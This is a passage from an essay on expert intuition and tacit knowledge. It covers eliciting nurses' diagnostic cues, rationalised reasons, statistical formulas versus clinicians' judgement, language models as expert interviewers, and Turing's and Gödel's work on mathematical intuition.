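Nurses in newborn intensive care rely on more signs than a sexer does, and the signs change from hour to hour. In the study behind Kahneman and Klein's example, published in 1993, Beth Crandall and Kathleen Getchell-Reiter asked 17 experienced nurses to recall babies whose condition they had recognised. When questioned in detail, the nurses described many signs they had left out or mentioned only vaguely when telling their stories freely. Of about 70 signs the nurses had used, 25 did not appear in the medical and nursing literature of the time. Kahneman and Klein add that a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, and that nurses at another hospital later confirmed the findings.

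The interviewers used a technique called the Critical Decision Method. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, describes how it worked in a later study of a different illness, a bowel infection that killed between 20 and 40% of the babies who developed it. Each interview lasted up to two hours and went like this:

1. The nurse recalls one baby in whom she suspected the illness and turned out to be right.
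2. She and the interviewer draw up a timeline of what happened.
3. The interviewer goes back along the timeline and asks what she was thinking and what she suspected at each point.
4. The nurse then recalls a baby for whom her hunch was wrong, and another in whom she missed the early signs or blamed something else.
5. The researchers mark each point at which her view of a baby changed, list the signs present and compare the lists across babies and hospitals.

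The questions work better than "how do you know?" because experts can answer them by remembering one baby instead of forming a theory about babies in general. The fourth step is also valuable because a sign that appears in false alarms too is a poor guide.

Militello interviewed 19 nurses and arranged the signs they mentioned into a simple scheme. One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly, make an experienced nurse suspicious, and she starts looking for more. If two or more appear together with signs of infection, she will usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge. A late sign, such as a hard belly or visible blood in the stool, calls for a doctor at once. Several textbooks had listed the same signs without separating early from late. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a review of studies that used the method, reports a similar pattern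 elsewhere, with nurses following combinations of faint signs over time and comparing them with the patient's earlier condition.

One of Militello's signs of infection is "look of the baby". An outsider can't apply it, because knowing what a sick baby looks like is much of what the interviews were supposed to explain. A new nurse can learn from the scheme when the baby's look matters and what to combine it with, but she still has to learn the look itself at the cot-side.

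The nurse studies also lack the test that made the chick study convincing. Nobody gave Militello's scheme to one group of nurses and checked whether they caught the illness earlier than nurses without it. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a database of US research grants, Crandall's team planned to have experienced and novice nurses judge whether a profile drawn from the interviews was valid and useful. But nurses could approve of a description because it matches what they believe about their work. A nurse who knows that the baby fell ill may also remember the signs as clearer than they were.

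Militello was surprised to find few differences between the 14 highly experienced nurses and the five newer ones. She suggests that two years on the job, which all the newer nurses had, may be enough to learn the strategies. Or the best nurses may have an advantage that the interviews did not bring out. The study cannot settle this because it compared what the nurses said, not how many sick babies they identified.

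### Reasons that played no part

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. When asked why, the shoppers gave reasons to do with the stockings themselves. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, almost all denied it.

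Nisbett and Wilson think that people in this situation work out a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. To test this, Nisbett and another colleague gave students a job applicant's file, varied details such as whether she had spilled coffee during an interview, and asked how much each detail had affected their opinion of her. For most of the qualities the students rated, their answers had little to do with the details' real effects but closely matched the guesses of people who had never seen the file. They were fairly accurate, however, about what had influenced their ratings of her intelligence.

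Critics soon questioned how widely these results apply. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report their thoughts quite reliably while working on a task, and go wrong mainly when asked afterwards why they did something. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) explained the stocking result differently. A shopper may work from left to right and switch to each new pair if it seems at least as good as the last. If so, she is judging quality, as she says, and the position of the stockings affects her choice only by setting the order in which she looks at them.

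A trick with photographs avoids this difficulty. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of women's faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in a few trials he used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. They noticed at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even if we count everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. Many explained a choice they had not made. One man said, with no sign of making it up, that he liked earrings. The woman he had chosen wore none, so this cannot have been the reason for his choice.

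The effect, known as choice blindness, has also appeared outside the laboratory. Hall and colleagues (2010) let supermarket customers taste two jams or smell two teas, then secretly switched them before asking about the preferred one. The customers detected no more than a third of the switches.

In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the faces, but for some choices a trained interviewer first helped the person recall the moment of choosing and describe it in detail. With this help, people noticed the swap 80% of the time. The method resembles the one used to interview the nurses, and the result suggests that people can recall more about a choice than they report when simply asked why they made it. But the interview may have helped just by fixing the chosen face in their memory, which would not show that they knew why they liked it.

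We can't tell from these experiments how often experts rationalise. The shoppers and students were giving opinions about things that hardly mattered to them, whereas chick sexers find out when they are wrong and lose money for it. But the nurses' interviewers could not have told a real cue from a made-up one by how sincere the nurse sounded. The chick study had a better check, because novices improved when they looked for the bulge, and they would not have if it were a rationalisation with no connection to a chick's sex.

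### When giving reasons does harm

Even an honest attempt to find reasons for a judgement can change it. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) asked students to taste five strawberry jams that food experts had ranked for a consumer magazine. Students who just rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55. For those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was only 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that these students wrote down whatever was easy to put into words and then adjusted their opinions to fit. A student might write that a jam had big lumps, for example, even if the lumps had little to do with how much they enjoyed it.

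Students who disagree with a magazine about jam are arguably not making a mistake. A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues (1993) used students' own satisfaction as the standard. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed their reasons were less happy with it a few weeks later. Basketball predictions provide a tougher test because they can be checked against the results. When Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine (1999) asked knowledgeable fans to predict tournament games, those who analysed their reasons did worse than those who went with their feelings.

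Giving reasons does not always have this effect. McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at predicting how much others would like an advertisement but better at estimating quantities such as the length of a river. People can estimate a river's length from facts they can state, but it is much harder to estimate an advertisement's appeal that way.

In 1990, Schooler found a related effect in which people who described a robber's face in words were later worse at picking him out of a line-up. When many laboratories jointly repeated the test in 2014, describing the face shortly before the line-up reduced correct identifications by 16 percentage points, while describing it 20 minutes before reduced them by only 4. This suggests that the harm may largely wear off. A nurse who describes her judgements to an interviewer on her day off probably doesn't put her next patient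 at risk, although asking her to justify each suspicion at the bedside might.

### Writing rules for expert systems

From the 1970s, programmers interviewed experts and tried to turn their answers into expert systems, programs that reach conclusions by applying hundreds or thousands of if–then rules. MYCIN, an early system from Stanford University, advised doctors on treating serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation, outside specialists rated its advice on ten cases of meningitis at least as highly as that of Stanford's own doctors. So interviews could produce rules that worked, at least in a narrow field.

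Getting the rules took so long that Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of the approach, called it the bottleneck. An engineer had to learn enough of the field to ask sensible questions, write rules from the answers and run the program on real cases. When the expert saw a wrong answer, she would mention an exception she hadn't thought of before. Each new rule could also interfere with old ones. Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, in *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, describe getting knowledge out of experts as a crucial step in the study of expertise. Researchers from several fields devised methods for it, including interviews and having experts think aloud while they worked.

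Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, notes that knowledge engineers had long found it hard to extract judgements that depend on fine perceptual distinctions and on context. For example, a programmer could enter most of Militello's scheme as rules within an hour, but a nurse would still have to judge the "look of the baby".

The format was also a problem. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a US Army report on the Critical Decision Method, criticises most techniques for trying to force an expert's account into the formats that expert systems already used. An expert who thinks of a past case has to turn it into a general rule before such a system can store it, and she may invent conditions that she never uses. Researchers can avoid the interview by fitting an equation to an expert's decisions, but then they don't hear her reasons.

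### Language models as interviewers

Language models have revived interest in elicitation, partly because experts' knowledge no longer has to be written entirely as rules. *BC Protocol* (2026) proposes a structured dialogue between two experts to collect their reasoning in ordinary language, which developers can then use to train a model. Experts may still rationalise their judgements in these dialogues, so the model may learn how they explain themselves more than how they judge.

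A language model can also conduct the interview. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) found that questions written by a language model were broadly similar to questions written by people, though one of the model's questions, about possible partners for a research proposal, missed something a specialist would naturally have asked about. The same paper describes a session on reading mammograms that took only an hour, but warns that this required a cooperative expert and a well-prepared human to guide the conversation. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) reports that free-form chat with a language model often fails to uncover the unstated needs of customers who want new software. *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs* (2026) concludes from earlier research that fluent questions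 are not enough, because an interviewer must also judge when to probe and how deeply. Interviewing therefore seems to be a partly tacit skill too.

In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) tested whether interviewing people helps a language model predict their answers to dilemmas. A model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. A second model predicted their answers from the transcripts and was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 39.2% without any transcript and 40.7% for always choosing the most popular answer. In 85% of the errors, according to a review by another model, the transcript contained nothing that pointed to the person's actual choice over the alternatives.

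The participants were ordinary adults, so the result is weak evidence about experts such as nurses. The interviewer asked them about broad areas of their lives and characters rather than about dilemmas like those in the test. The Critical Decision Method starts from the kind of cases that researchers want to understand. Su and colleagues did not try this, and it would be the natural next experiment.

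In their tutoring experiment, Cho and colleagues instead had a model infer the experts' steps from their replies to pupils. The advantage over interviews looks smaller in the details than in the headline result. It was about half a point on a ten-point scale, and they found a clear difference only in how caring the novices' replies were, not in how useful they were to the pupil. The model's second step was to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and about 60% of the replies from novices who had read it began with something like "Good try".

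The expert tutors had also mentioned encouragement, but the guidance from their interviews listed it only as one of ten options under each of two steps, where a novice could easily overlook it. So at least part of the model's advantage came from making the advice more prominent. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, and they scored about as well overall when it used general tips on correcting students, from a college and a university, as when it used the steps inferred from experts. The inferred steps did lead to more useful replies, which is some evidence that they contained knowledge specific to teaching mathematics and not just advice on being polite.

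## Can a formula do the work of an expert's judgement?

Cho and colleagues worked out tutors' methods from their replies to pupils, without asking the tutors for reasons. Psychologists did something similar with clinicians in the 1960s, but they fitted equations to the clinicians' decisions. The equations were often more accurate than the clinicians whose judgements they copied.

### Fitting an equation to a judge

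Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, imagines a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who estimates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide. To model the psychologist's judgement, a researcher would first turn the cues he uses into numbers, such as how many earlier attempts the caller has made and whether a weapon is at hand (1 for yes, 0 for no). The researcher would then weight the cues in an equation so that its results match the psychologist's ratings of many callers as closely as possible, and could use it to rate new callers.

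The equation only copies the psychologist's opinions, so the researcher can build it without knowing which callers later attempted suicide. It can still be more accurate than he is, because his ratings vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the caller. Goldberg points out that a clinician "has his days". When he is bored or tired, he might rate a caller 5 whom he would have rated 7 on a better day. The equation avoids this error because it always gives the same rating to the same cues. But it also leaves out anything useful he does that a weighted sum cannot reproduce, so it will be more accurate than he is only if the error it removes outweighs the skill it loses.

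### Twenty-nine clinicians and 861 patients

Goldberg tested this on his 29 clinicians, using data that Meehl had collected from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each clinician had read the test profiles of 861 patients with a clear diagnosis and rated, on an 11-step scale, how psychotic each patient seemed. Psychologists widely believed that the diagnosis depended on the overall pattern of the scores, so an equation that just added up weighted scores should have done badly.

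Goldberg measured accuracy as the correlation between the ratings and the diagnoses.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with the diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |
| Typical model of a clinician | 0.31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 |
| Most accurate model | 0.43 |
| Simple formula using five of the test's scales | 0.44 |
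| Best-fitting weighted sum of all 11 scales | 0.46 |

For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model was more accurate. The typical gain was small, and even the best results in the table are modest. But the models' advantage largely persisted on new cases. When Goldberg fitted each model to only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

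Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings helped more than modelling them one at a time. Different people's lapses tend to cancel out in an average, which leaves less error for a model to remove. However, averaging requires all 29 to read every profile.

Another weakness of the study is that every correlation in the table measures agreement with other clinicians' diagnoses, which may have been wrong.

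### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained his result with an equation based on the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Brunswik compared judgement to looking through a lens. We cannot see directly whether a stranger is intelligent or whether it will rain tomorrow, so we infer it from cues, which are related both to the truth and to our judgement. Other psychologists put this into mathematical form in 1964:

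accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

To calculate the terms, a researcher uses the same cues to fit two equations, one that predicts the judge's ratings (the model of the judge) and one that predicts the true outcomes.

- **Accuracy** is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes.
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the equation that predicts them. It measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the outcome.
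- **Rs** is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model of the judge. It measures how consistently the judge follows a weighted sum.
- **G** is the correlation between the results of the two equations. It is high if the judge weights the cues in roughly the right way.
- **C** is the correlation between the errors of the two equations. It is positive if the judge tends to give a higher rating than the model predicts in the same cases where the outcome is higher than its equation predicts.

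The model of the judge has an accuracy of G × Re, because it weights the cues as the judge does but with perfect consistency.

Suppose G is 0.95, Re is 0.8 and Rs is 0.7, so the judge has a good sense of which cues matter but applies it unevenly. If C is 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.53, while the model's is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If C is 0.6 instead, the second part of the equation matters too. Its square roots are 0.6 and about 0.71, so it adds 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.26. This raises the judge's accuracy to 0.79, above the model's 0.76. With these values of G, Re and Rs, C must be above about 0.53 for the judge to be more accurate than the model.

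Goldberg's clinicians were nowhere near that. On average, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C only 0.08. They did notice something that the weighted sums missed, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

C measures valid judgement that the linear model misses. This may include tacit knowledge, but it can also include knowledge that is easy to put into words. The nurses Militello interviewed became much more worried when early bowel signs appeared together with signs of infection. A weighted sum adds the two kinds of sign separately, with no extra term for the combination. If the combination really is more dangerous than the sum suggests, a nurse who responds to it will have a positive C, even though Militello wrote the rule down in a sentence. C will also rise if the judge uses a cue that the researcher forgot to record. For example, the psychologist at the suicide prevention centre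 might notice that a caller is drunk, and would say so if anyone asked.

C depends on the kind of model as well as on the judge. A neural network like the one Spangher and colleagues trained on readers' and editors' preferences can, when fitted to the same ratings, pick up combinations that a weighted sum leaves out. A positive C therefore does not prove that any part of the judgement is impossible to put into words. An equation may also fit a clinician's ratings closely even if he has no idea what weights he is using, so a C of zero does not prove that he can explain his judgement.

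### Clinicians against statistical formulas

A model of the judge is most useful when nobody knows how past cases turned out. When researchers do know, they can test an expert directly against a formula that doesn't copy anyone's decisions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes one of the earliest tests. In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 prisoners released on parole in Illinois. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, were in the man's favour or against him. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at identifying the men who would succeed, but much worse at identifying those who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

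In 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude test and school marks. The counsellors also had questionnaires, further test results and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

Meehl's 1954 review compared formulas with experts and, after a later correction to one result, the formulas were at least as accurate in every study. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 of the many comparisons that followed. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In an earlier count of the same studies, Grove and Meehl found the formula clearly ahead in 64, the clinicians ahead in 8 and no clear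 difference in the other 64. In most of the studies, the clinicians had more information than the formula used. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

Nearly half of the studies in Grove and Meehl's count were ties, though people sometimes summarise this research by saying that formulas beat experts. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because the formula is usually cheaper. That is a good reason to use the formula, but it does not show that the expert judges badly.

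Clinicians often object that statistics describe groups, whereas a clinician has to treat an individual. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who has to play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one live round and a revolver with five. Even though he will play only once, he would be foolish to ignore the odds. They admit that a patient belongs to many groups with different recovery rates, and that it may be unclear which rate to use. But the clinician has the same problem when he relies on his experience of similar patients.

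A formula may also need an expert to supply some of its inputs. In 1941, Phyllis Wittman published a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 items. Some were factual, such as how long the illness had lasted, and others were highly interpretive, such as a psychiatrist's impression of the patient's character. The scale correctly predicted 90% of the remissions, compared with 52% for the psychiatrists. A hospital could similarly ask a nurse to rate the "look of the baby" from 1 to 5 and enter the number into a formula with the other signs.

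### Random weights

In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes went further and showed that even a crude formula can work. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, he described equations whose weights were random except for their sign, which was fixed in advance so that a cue that pointed towards psychosis, for example, always counted towards it. On Goldberg's patients, these equations had an average accuracy of 0.30, almost the same as the 0.31 of the models fitted to the clinicians. Giving every cue the same weight did slightly better, at 0.34.

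A similar comparison used students whom the University of Oregon had admitted to graduate study. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students. The correlation was 0.25 for the model of the committee and 0.48 for a formula with equal weights.

Crude weights work because good cues often overlap. A student with high test scores usually has good marks too, so moving some weight from one to the other changes few rankings. Precise weights still help when researchers have enough past cases to estimate them, and Grove and Meehl found that weighted equations gave the best results overall.

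Goldberg's models of the clinicians predicted better than the clinicians did, but so did Dawes's equations with random weights. The models' success is therefore poor evidence that they had captured anything distinctive about how each clinician thought. The random equations kept only the list of cues and the direction in which each one points. Dawes thought that people are good at choosing cues and bad at combining them. If he was right, a formula can do much of an expert's work using the knowledge she could most easily have told us.

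Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel (2020) tested the same idea with experts who assessed managers and predicted their performance at work. The researchers generated 10,000 equations with random weights and compared them with the experts in three samples. In one sample, 77% of the equations were more accurate than the experts, and in the other two, all of them were.

### How much experts add

Many of the people in this research were students judging unfamiliar cases, so the average results may be unfair to experts. Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), combined studies that had used the lens model equation, covering 259 judgement tasks and nearly 320,000 judgements. The average accuracy was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of the judges. C averaged 0.17 in tasks with experts and 0.03 in tasks with novices, so experts did seem to add more that a linear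 model missed, though still only a little. In the worked example, a C of 0.17 would raise the judge's accuracy from 0.53 to 0.60, far below the model's 0.76. The journal version of the paper (2008) covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks.

Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues. In tasks with more cues, judges were much more accurate when they had to work out the cues for themselves (0.62) than when researchers gave them the values (0.46). The models' advantage was also smaller when judges had to work out the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that working out the cues may be the key to good performance. If so, a clinician who receives a page of scores is at a disadvantage, much as the chick sexers were when they worked from photographs.

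Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at tasks that resembled real decisions and excluded studies in which the judges received feedback. Linear models of the judges' own judgements were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the 52 remaining tasks. The models improved on novices by an average of 0.12 but on experts by only 0.03, with a margin of error for experts from −0.07 to 0.10. Replacing an expert with such a model may therefore bring no gain in accuracy. In four temperature and rainfall forecasting tasks, the models and the forecasters were equally accurate. However, Kaufmann and Wittmann did not find clear evidence that the models' advantage depended on the judges' expertise.

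### The broken leg

Many professionals say they use both a formula and their own judgement. Grove and Meehl reply that this is impossible when the two disagree. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee expects him to do badly, the school still has to admit or reject him.

In a 1957 article, Meehl himself imagined a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor announces that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible sociologist would stick with the equation. It doesn't include broken legs because they are rare, and none occurred among the several hundred people whose behaviour the sociologist used to build it. But he knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get to the cinema, so even without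 having seen a similar case, he can predict that the professor will stay at home.

The broken-leg example, which people often cite in defence of expert intuition, involves no tacit knowledge. The doctor can state the fact, anyone can check it, and one sentence can explain why it matters. The example shows that a formula cannot list every relevant fact in advance, much as Dreyfus argued about rules. It gives much less support to an expert who overrides a formula because a case "feels different".

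An expert who overrides a formula's yes-or-no predictions will improve on it only if more than half of the predictions she reverses are wrong. This is a high standard when the formula is usually right. Suppose it is right in 80 cases out of 100. If she reverses ten of its predictions at random, she will on average correct two mistakes and create eight new ones, so the number of correct predictions falls from 80 to 74.

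Experts often override a formula when they shouldn't. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 review that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) found a similar pattern at 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner. On average their exceptions made the hiring worse, though they might have had good reasons that the test missed, such as a better impression in the interview.

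Expert judgement does better in sales forecasting. Robert Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined over 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies, where staff could adjust computer-generated figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. A plausible reason is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a big customer cancelling an order, and small ones when they merely feel that the figure is wrong. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, probably because staff were too optimistic about sales.

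Experts can also differ greatly in how well they choose when to overrule a formula. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues found some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

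## How much of mathematical intuition can proof replace?

Proof has the best chance of replacing intuition in mathematics, because a correct proof settles a claim for everyone who accepts its axioms, however the claim first came to mind. Psychologists comparing a clinician with a formula have a less strict test. They need some other way to find out which patients were really psychotic, and that method can be wrong too.

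### Discovery and proof

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in *Science and Method* (1908) that we prove by logic and discover by intuition. His best-known example comes from his own work. He had been studying a new class of functions when he left home for a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt completely certain, carried on with his conversation and checked the result when he got home. He also warned that this feeling of certainty often deceives people, who find out only when they try to write the proof.

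The Austrian mathematician Hans Hahn trusted intuition much less. Chudnoff's *In Search of Intuition* quotes him calling it "a wholly unreliable guide". One of Hahn's examples is a curve that Giuseppe Peano described in 1890, which passes through every point of a square. Most people feel that this is impossible, because a curve has no width and so should leave gaps however tightly it zigzags.

To build such a curve, take a line one unit long and a square with sides of one unit. Cut the line into nine equal pieces and the square into nine equal squares. Assign the pieces to the squares in order, going up the first column, down the second and up the third. Repeat this for each piece and its square, choosing the order so that each new path starts next to where the previous one ended. After n rounds there are 9ⁿ pieces of line and 9ⁿ squares with sides of 1/3ⁿ. Any point in the original square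 lies inside a series of ever smaller squares, and the matching pieces of line shrink to a single point. The curve takes that point of the line to that point of the square, so it passes through every point of the square. It has no jumps, because neighbouring pieces of line always go to neighbouring squares, whose sides shrink towards zero.

The intuition about gaps is correct for any zigzag with a finite number of turns, and fails only for the curve that the zigzags approach. Benoit Mandelbrot, who became famous for his work on such shapes, replied that Hahn was "dead wrong" and that mathematicians could train their intuition to deal with these examples. Many people find the curve less strange once they have seen how it works. Hahn's verdict also goes further than his evidence, since a list of failures doesn't show how often intuition fails. But mathematicians needed Peano's proof to learn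 that this intuition required retraining.

### Turing on intuition and ingenuity

Proofs depend on intuition too, because a reader has to see that each step follows. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), the mathematician Alan Turing divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition means making spontaneous judgements, which are often but not always correct. Ingenuity means arranging propositions, and sometimes drawings, so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps that remain.

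Turing's example is that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, as 60 does into 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. Someone might judge this to be true by intuition alone. A detailed argument reaches the same conclusion and still uses intuitive judgements, but these are less open to criticism than the original judgement.

A formal system reduces the need for intuition further. Mathematicians use their intuition once, to choose axioms and rules that they can see are valid. After that, they need only the ingenuity to find a useful sequence of steps. In principle, patience could replace even ingenuity, as Turing put it, because a machine could produce every possible proof in turn until it reached the one they wanted. Kurt Gödel's results of 1931 ended some mathematicians' hope that a finite set of rules could replace all the intuitive judgements in mathematics.

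### What Gödel proved

*Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, by the logician Solomon Feferman, explains the theorems for any formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic, is consistent, and has proofs a machine can check. Peano arithmetic is a standard system for whole numbers, and its axioms include the two for addition that prove two and two make four. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation.

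To prove his first incompleteness theorem, Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then built a sentence, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in the formal system S". If S proved G, a machine could confirm the proof by calculation, so S would also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore cannot prove G. Since that is what G means, G is true.

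Gödel also showed that Peano arithmetic can reproduce this reasoning and prove "if S is consistent, then G". If S could prove its own consistency, it could therefore also prove G, which it can't do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is the second incompleteness theorem.

### Adding consistency at every stage

Anyone who relies on Peano arithmetic presumably believes that it is consistent. Turing asked what would happen if mathematicians kept adding beliefs of this kind as axioms. In a simplified version, the first stages are:

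T₀ = Peano arithmetic
T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent"
T₂ = T₁ + "T₁ is consistent"

Each stage proves something that the one before could not. T_ω combines all the finite stages, and the next stage, T_ω₊₁, adds that T_ω is consistent. The subscripts are ordinals, which extend the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on beyond the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite ones is ω, and the next is ω + 1.

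A machine can't hold an infinite list of stages, so it needs a notation for each ordinal. For ω, the notation is a program that lists the stages leading up to it. Many programs can stand for the same ordinal, and the theory at that stage depends on which program the mathematician uses.

Turing proved that these theories are complete for statements that every whole number passes some mechanical test. For every true statement of this kind, some notation for ω + 1 gives a theory that proves it. His example was Fermat's last theorem, then still unproved, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A machine can number the possible solutions and test them one by one.

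The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* gives a version of the proof. Applied to Fermat, it works as follows:

1. Write a program that tests the possible solutions in order. As long as all of them fail, the program lists the ordinary stages 0, 1, 2 and so on.
2. If a solution turns up, the program switches to listing a stage that comes after the end of its own list.
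3. If Fermat was right, the switch never happens, and the program is a correct notation for ω.
4. If he was wrong, the theory at the end of the list, T_ω, includes a later stage with the axiom that T_ω is consistent. T_ω then proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it must be inconsistent.
5. So if T_ω is consistent, Fermat was right. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, and the next stage adds that T_ω is consistent. That stage therefore proves Fermat's last theorem.

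The proof is valid, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether Fermat was right. To trust the last stage, she has to know that the program really is a notation for ω. This means knowing that the program never finds a solution, which is Fermat's last theorem. Turing himself called the completeness result "of no value", since anyone who accepted the notation would be assuming the theorem. The proof depends entirely on the odd definition of the list. The long series of consistency statements contributes nothing to it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

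Turing expected his method to cover a wider class of statements, those saying that infinitely many numbers have some property, such as that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2. He could not prove that it did, and Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, recount how Feferman showed in 1962 that it did not with the axioms Turing added. Feferman then added an axiom stronger than Turing's at each stage. Under this axiom, if the previous theory proves that a particular number has a property expressible in the language of arithmetic, then the number does have it. With these axioms, for every true statement of arithmetic, some notation leads to a theory that proves it.

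Pakhomov and colleagues also worked out how long the sequences must be. Statements that alternate more often between "for every number" and "there is a number" can require longer ones. But recognising a suitable notation is still at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true. No mechanical method can pick out the valid notations either, as Turing had already proved for his own system. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), Feferman himself stressed that his result had limited significance for what people can know.

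The construction does isolate the part of the work that needs judgement. Turing wanted a logic that shows clearly which steps use intuition and which are purely formal, and that puts as little strain on intuition as possible. In his system, every intuitive step is a judgement that a formula is a valid notation for an ordinal, and a machine can do the rest.

### Can a mathematician see more than any machine?

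J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, went much further than Gödel and concluded that no machine can match the human mind. Suppose someone claims that a certain machine produces exactly the mathematical truths that a human mind can establish. The machine corresponds to a formal system, so we can construct the system's sentence G. The machine cannot produce G, but we can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true. So the machine doesn't match the mind, and the same argument works against any other machine.

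Paul Benacerraf and Hilary Putnam objected that Gödel's argument proves only that G is true if the system is consistent. The machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, which the machine cannot prove, we would have to know that the system is consistent. If the system matches our own mathematical thinking, that means knowing that we are consistent ourselves.

Lucas had anticipated this objection. He argued that a machine cannot conclude that it is consistent, but a mind that isn't a machine can. This assumes what he set out to prove. He also said that we must assume our own consistency if we are to think at all, and that we can decide to be consistent by giving up one side of any contradiction we find. That policy is sensible, but it does not rule out contradictions we have not found. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms that Gottlob Frege had published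 as a logical foundation for arithmetic. Frege had been careful and willing to correct mistakes, but his system had been inconsistent for years without his knowing it. Turing wrote that we do not know whether everything provable about numbers in the system he started from is true.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument and, in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), concluded more modestly that mathematicians do not find truths by following an algorithm they could know to be sound. They might still follow one they could not know to be sound. Penrose replied that mathematicians find and correct their errors, so we can reasonably treat an idealised mathematician as consistent. But the argument requires this mathematician to know with mathematical certainty that he is consistent, and Feferman asks whether even he could know that. Penrose later offered a new version meant to avoid the problem,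 but logicians including Stewart Shapiro and Per Lindström criticised that too.

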